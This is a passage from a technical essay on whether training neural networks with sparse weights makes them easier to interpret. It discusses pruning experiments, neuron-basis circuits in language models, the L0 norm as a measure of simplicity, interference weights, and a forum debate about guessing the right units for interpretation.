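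- Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, continued training models of up to 7 billion weights with a penalty on attention. They kept the original loss with about 0.4% of the attention connections, and report that the remaining pattern was easier to interpret. These are connections between tokens, not weights.

Both methods do more than delete weights. Factorisation creates new units, and the attention penalty changes the computation through training. Simple pruning followed by brief retraining does less of both, so when a network is made sparse may matter less than whether it can reorganise.

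Width is another possible explanation. Zhang's pruned models keep the dense model's width, whereas Gao and colleagues got better results by widening theirs. But Gao's circuits also shrank when model size was fixed, so circuits can have fewer edges without extra width. Nobody has widened a vision transformer while keeping its number of non-zero weights constant.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) separates the effect of width from that of sparsity. Its five-layer model of children's stories has ordinary dense weights, but in each MLP only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons pass on a signal. A language model describes each neuron from the text that activates it most, then uses the description to predict whether the neuron responds to new examples. The neuron's score reflects how well these predictions do, and guessing gives 0.5. The sparse model averaged 0.866,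 compared with 0.667 for a dense model of the same width and 0.605 for a narrower dense model with the same loss. Width therefore accounts for little of the gain, and the uncertainty ranges of the two dense models overlap.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a smaller dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and found that each of its neurons combined about 150 of the original neurons. This suggests that pruning at a fixed width might fail because deleting weights does not create new neurons for the concepts that a dense neuron mixes together. But the experiment concerns activation sparsity, so it does not show that widening a weight-sparse image model would help.

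The models also differ in sparsity. Pruning DeiT-III to 90% sparsity with Wanda leaves each hidden neuron with 77 of its 768 input weights, and the retrained models classify only about 62% of images correctly, down from 83.7%. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep 1 weight in 1,000. Pruning the vision transformer that far would probably ruin its accuracy, so it may never reach the sparsity at which the language models' circuits become small.

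Finally, the tasks are different. Closing a string requires copying one fact from one earlier token, whereas recognising an alligator may draw on its shape, skin, posture and surroundings. Zhang cites one result that suggests images are not the whole obstacle. Golechha and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks to be modular and obtained smaller class circuits, although the modules were no more specialised for particular classes. None of these studies runs a direct test, which would apply the same training method and the same way of measuring circuits to both kinds of data.

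## Whether the fewest weights make the clearest network

There are three main reasons to expect sparse weights to make a network easier to understand. First, a computation with fewer connections is easier to trace. Second, spreading a concept over many units takes many connections, so a network with few connections should represent each concept with only a few units. For example, writing a signal to 100 residual channels and reading it back takes 200 non-zero weights, while using one channel takes two. Third, a network with fewer non-zero weights should have a shorter description.

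### A graph of 539 weights

An early experiment on MNIST digits tested the first of these ideas by drawing a whole network. The network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units each and 26,432 connection weights, and it classified over 95% of the digits correctly. The researchers pruned every layer with the lottery ticket method until 539 weights remained, which lowered the accuracy to 90.5%. They then drew the computation as a graph with 963 points and 1,173 links, but found it too dense to give much insight.

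A different drawing helped a little. The first hidden layer connects directly to the pixels, so one can show each unit's incoming weights as a picture. Some pictures had recognisable shapes and others looked like random pixels, but the later layers were still hard to follow.

The researchers then left the first layer unpruned and pruned only the later ones. This network kept 95% of its weights, more than 46 times as many as the first network, and was 93.5% accurate. Its graph was clearer, because the later layers had several times fewer connections than in the first network and a picture of 784 weights is no harder to look at than a picture of ten, but the pictures were less clear. The researchers judged clarity by eye, so the comparison is more an illustration than a measurement.

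The drawings did show that the network's score for the digit 2 was constant, so it chose 2 whenever all the other scores were low enough. A commenter also noticed in them that pixels near the bottom edge counted against a 1, and suggested that this was because MNIST centres each digit on its centre of mass. A 7 is top-heavy, so its foot reaches lower than the foot of a 1.

The method did not work for convolutional networks. The researchers pruned one to 187 connection weights, and it had 80% accuracy, but the graph for a single digit still had 1,659 points. A convolution uses each weight at many places in the image, but the L0 norm counts that weight only once.

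Tracing connections also helps little if one doesn't know what they connect. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested the assumption that sparse attention shows which words influenced a text classifier. Attention links internal vectors rather than words, and on three tasks the researchers found only a weak relationship between a word and the vector at its position, with or without sparse attention. A single strong link to the position of "terrible" therefore does not show that the word "terrible" decided the classification.

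### Clear units in dense networks

The second idea, that a shortage of connections keeps concepts from spreading over many units, assumes that dense weights are an important cause of the mixing. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable, and many researchers took this as evidence of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the real causes were flaws in the architecture and weak tools for studying it. Cammarata reports that with later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this explanation as a working hypothesis, but it fits the finding that pruning GoogLeNet barely changed how interpretable its units were.

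Dense language models can also have small circuits. Many researchers study these models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are extra networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared SAE features with ordinary neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They kept the units with the largest estimated effect on the choice, mean-ablated the rest, and computed

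$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, for the circuit $C$, the full model $M$, and the model with everything ablated ($\varnothing$). If these differences are 3.8, 4 and 0, the result is 0.95. Arora and colleagues call this faithfulness. It tests only whether the circuit is sufficient, and they also tested whether it was necessary.

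About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, so the neurons were about as sparse as the SAE features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP's output, where the last matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which ties the computation to those coordinates. The residual stream can be rotated freely, so it isn't tied to particular coordinates in this way.

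A circuit with few neurons can still have many weights. Each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, so 200 different neurons have about 2.5 million. The result shows that a behaviour can depend on few units even if the network doesn't have a low L0 norm, but it doesn't show that a person could follow every weight between those units.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its selected experts on each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

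Larger models are sparser in proportion, but leave a person with more neurons to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

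### One unit with several jobs

The main objection to using the L0 norm as a measure of clarity is that a network can also save weights by using one unit for several purposes. Suppose a linear network has ten inputs, and each output is the sum of every input except one:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \neq i} x_j .$$

Connecting the inputs directly to the outputs takes 90 non-zero weights. The reader can see at once that $y_3$ does not depend on $x_3$, because no connection joins them. Adding up all ten inputs in a middle unit $s$, copying each input to its own middle unit, and computing $y_i = s - x_i$ takes only 40 weights. But now two paths lead from $x_3$ to $y_3$, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1, and the reader has to notice that they cancel. The sparser network has fewer connections to trace, but each is less informative.

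Two networks with the same L0 norm can also differ in clarity. The unit $h = f_1 - f_2$ from the discussion of superposition stores two signals with four non-zero weights, two in and two out. Giving each signal its own unit also takes four weights. The wider version is easier to read, and it still works when both signals are on. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that widening a model at a fixed L0 norm made its circuits smaller.

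Cancelling paths occur in trained models too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer model with a feature that is strongly active only at line breaks. The weights that matter most to this feature come from the tokens for line breaks and other whitespace. Its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, but information about position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Someone who looked only at the largest weights could wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. This model is dense, so the problem is not limited to sparse training.

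How much reuse hurts interpretability depends on whether the uses have something in common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a Llama neuron that adds "John" to the prediction both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer John. The neuron activates on two seemingly unrelated subjects, but its output has one meaning. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That is reassuring for ordinary models, but training a network to have as few non-zero weights as possible rewards sharing units more.

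### Two sparsest networks with different stories

Even if the fewest weights did make the clearest network, there might be more than one such network. Suppose a linear network has two inputs, two middle units and two outputs, and must compute

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2 .$$

One solution copies the inputs to the middle units and adds them in the last layer. Another adds them in the first layer and copies the results to the outputs. Both have five non-zero weights, and no network of this shape can do better. (Both matrices must be invertible, so each has at least two non-zero entries. If each had exactly two, every output would depend on only one input.)

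The first middle unit represents $x_1$ in one network and $x_1 + x_2$ in the other. Someone who found only one of these networks could describe it correctly and still be wrong about where the original network does the addition. Removing the middle layer lowers the minimum to three non-zero weights and leaves no middle unit to interpret. The L0 norm can be used to rank networks, but not to choose which architectures to allow or to tell which of two tied networks resembles the original.

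### Other measures of simplicity

The third idea was that fewer non-zero weights make a shorter description, but repetition can shorten a description without lowering the L0 norm. For example, sliding a 3×3 filter over a 28×28 image produces 676 outputs, so an ordinary matrix that does the same thing has 6,084 non-zero weights. Nine numbers and a rule for repeating them describe that matrix completely. A matrix with 1,000 unrelated weights in random places has a lower L0 norm but a much longer description.

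Parameter decomposition tries to shorten the description of what a network does on each input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, an early version, writes a trained network's weights as a sum of components. In AXRP's episode *41* (2025), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lee Sharkey lists three requirements:

- The components are faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights.
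- They are minimal, so the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each is simple. Otherwise one could keep the whole network as a single component and explain nothing.

A component is simple here if it involves few matrices and has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. A matrix can have low rank but a high L0 norm, or the reverse. The 10×10 matrix of ones has rank 1 and 100 non-zero weights, while the 10×10 identity matrix has rank 10 and only 10 non-zero weights. Rank also does not depend on the choice of coordinates, which helps when nobody knows the right ones. Rotating the two-signal channel doubled its L0 norm but left the rank of each matrix at 2.

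The minimality requirement also differs from a low L0 norm. A model may need thousands of components to store all its knowledge but only a handful to answer one question. The L0 norm counts every nonzero weight, whether or not a given input uses it.

Other methods look for sparse interactions between learned features. Jacobian SAEs are autoencoders trained so that each feature after an MLP depends on few of the features before it. Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders are replacement networks for MLPs in which training removes most of the connections between features. These methods leave the original model unchanged, but their features only approximate its activity.

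### Removing interference

If most connections between features are interference, deleting them should reveal a simpler network. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the one-layer model has to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only do harm. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so it rarely affects the prediction.

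The study therefore scores each connection by its effect instead of its size. Effectiveness is how much the connection changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it. Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness put the correct token, "E", in second place and moved "utions" far down the list. Pruning by effectiveness also did better than pruning by size at every level of sparsity.

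Still, about 48% of a random sample of connections had a positive average helpfulness, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. By the study's estimate, keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the 331 million connections, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. Even 2.43% is about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of weights in the original model, so removing interference doesn't produce a very sparse network here. The study's tentative explanation is the choice of features, since the same model can be dense in one set of coordinates and sparse in another.

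The same deletions are not possible in the original model because each connection between features is a product of entries from the model's weight matrices, and changing those entries would also change many other connections. Interference can therefore keep a network's L0 norm high even when the computation that matters is sparse.

### Guessing what the right parts are

All these measures build in an assumption about what a simple network looks like. *Why Not Just Train for Interpretability?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, argues that such assumptions are bound to fail if people guess them. The first character proposes decision trees, which are easy to read one at a time. The narrator replies that random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, turned out to be about as hard to interpret as neural networks. The narrator says that the world has its own natural divisions,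 and that guessing them is like drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city.

The second character proposes sparsity. The narrator agrees that the world has sparse structure but objects that this does not settle details such as which quantity to make sparse and which penalty to use. A wrong guess will produce a mess that gives little indication of what to try next. The objection applies to the L0 norm because the number of non-zero weights depends on the coordinates and the architecture.

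Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, replied that crude guesses have already worked better than this argument predicts. SAEs assume only that features are rarely active. That isn't enough to determine the true concepts, but Gao thinks SAE features are closer to them than neurons are. Requiring sparse interactions as well helped further, since circuits that used to need many tangled SAE features now had a simple form. Gao suggests adding constraints one at a time and checking whether each makes the model clearer.

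Arora and colleagues found that neurons gave circuits as sparse as those from SAE features, which weakens the first step of this reply. The second step requires the small circuits in weight-sparse models to be faithful, and Drori's experiments cast doubt on that. But Gao's more general point, that one can learn something from an imperfect constraint, holds despite both problems, because the bracket circuit correctly predicted the model's mistakes.

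Another commenter said that a weak sparsity penalty leaves the network almost as messy as before, while a strong one makes it far less capable for the same computation. Gao replied that the estimate of 100 to 1,000 times more computation for sparse training is pessimistic, because the project had put little effort into efficiency. Gao also thought that an interpretable model 100 times behind the best ones would still be very valuable.

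A third commenter had trained a DNA language model to be interpretable and hoped to find one neuron for each of two patterns, both 22 letters long. Instead, the commenter found groups of neurons, each active at one position in the pattern. The most useful tool was a table of similarities between the model's activations, which did not require guessing the parts in advance. This is one person's experience with one model, but it supports the dialogue's warning, since anyone using a method that required one neuron per pattern would have looked for the wrong thing.

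For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain networks fully by describing their parts and how those parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey says the team shifted because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and because the team increasingly has to find out why a model misbehaved. That work concerns models already in use, which have dense weights.
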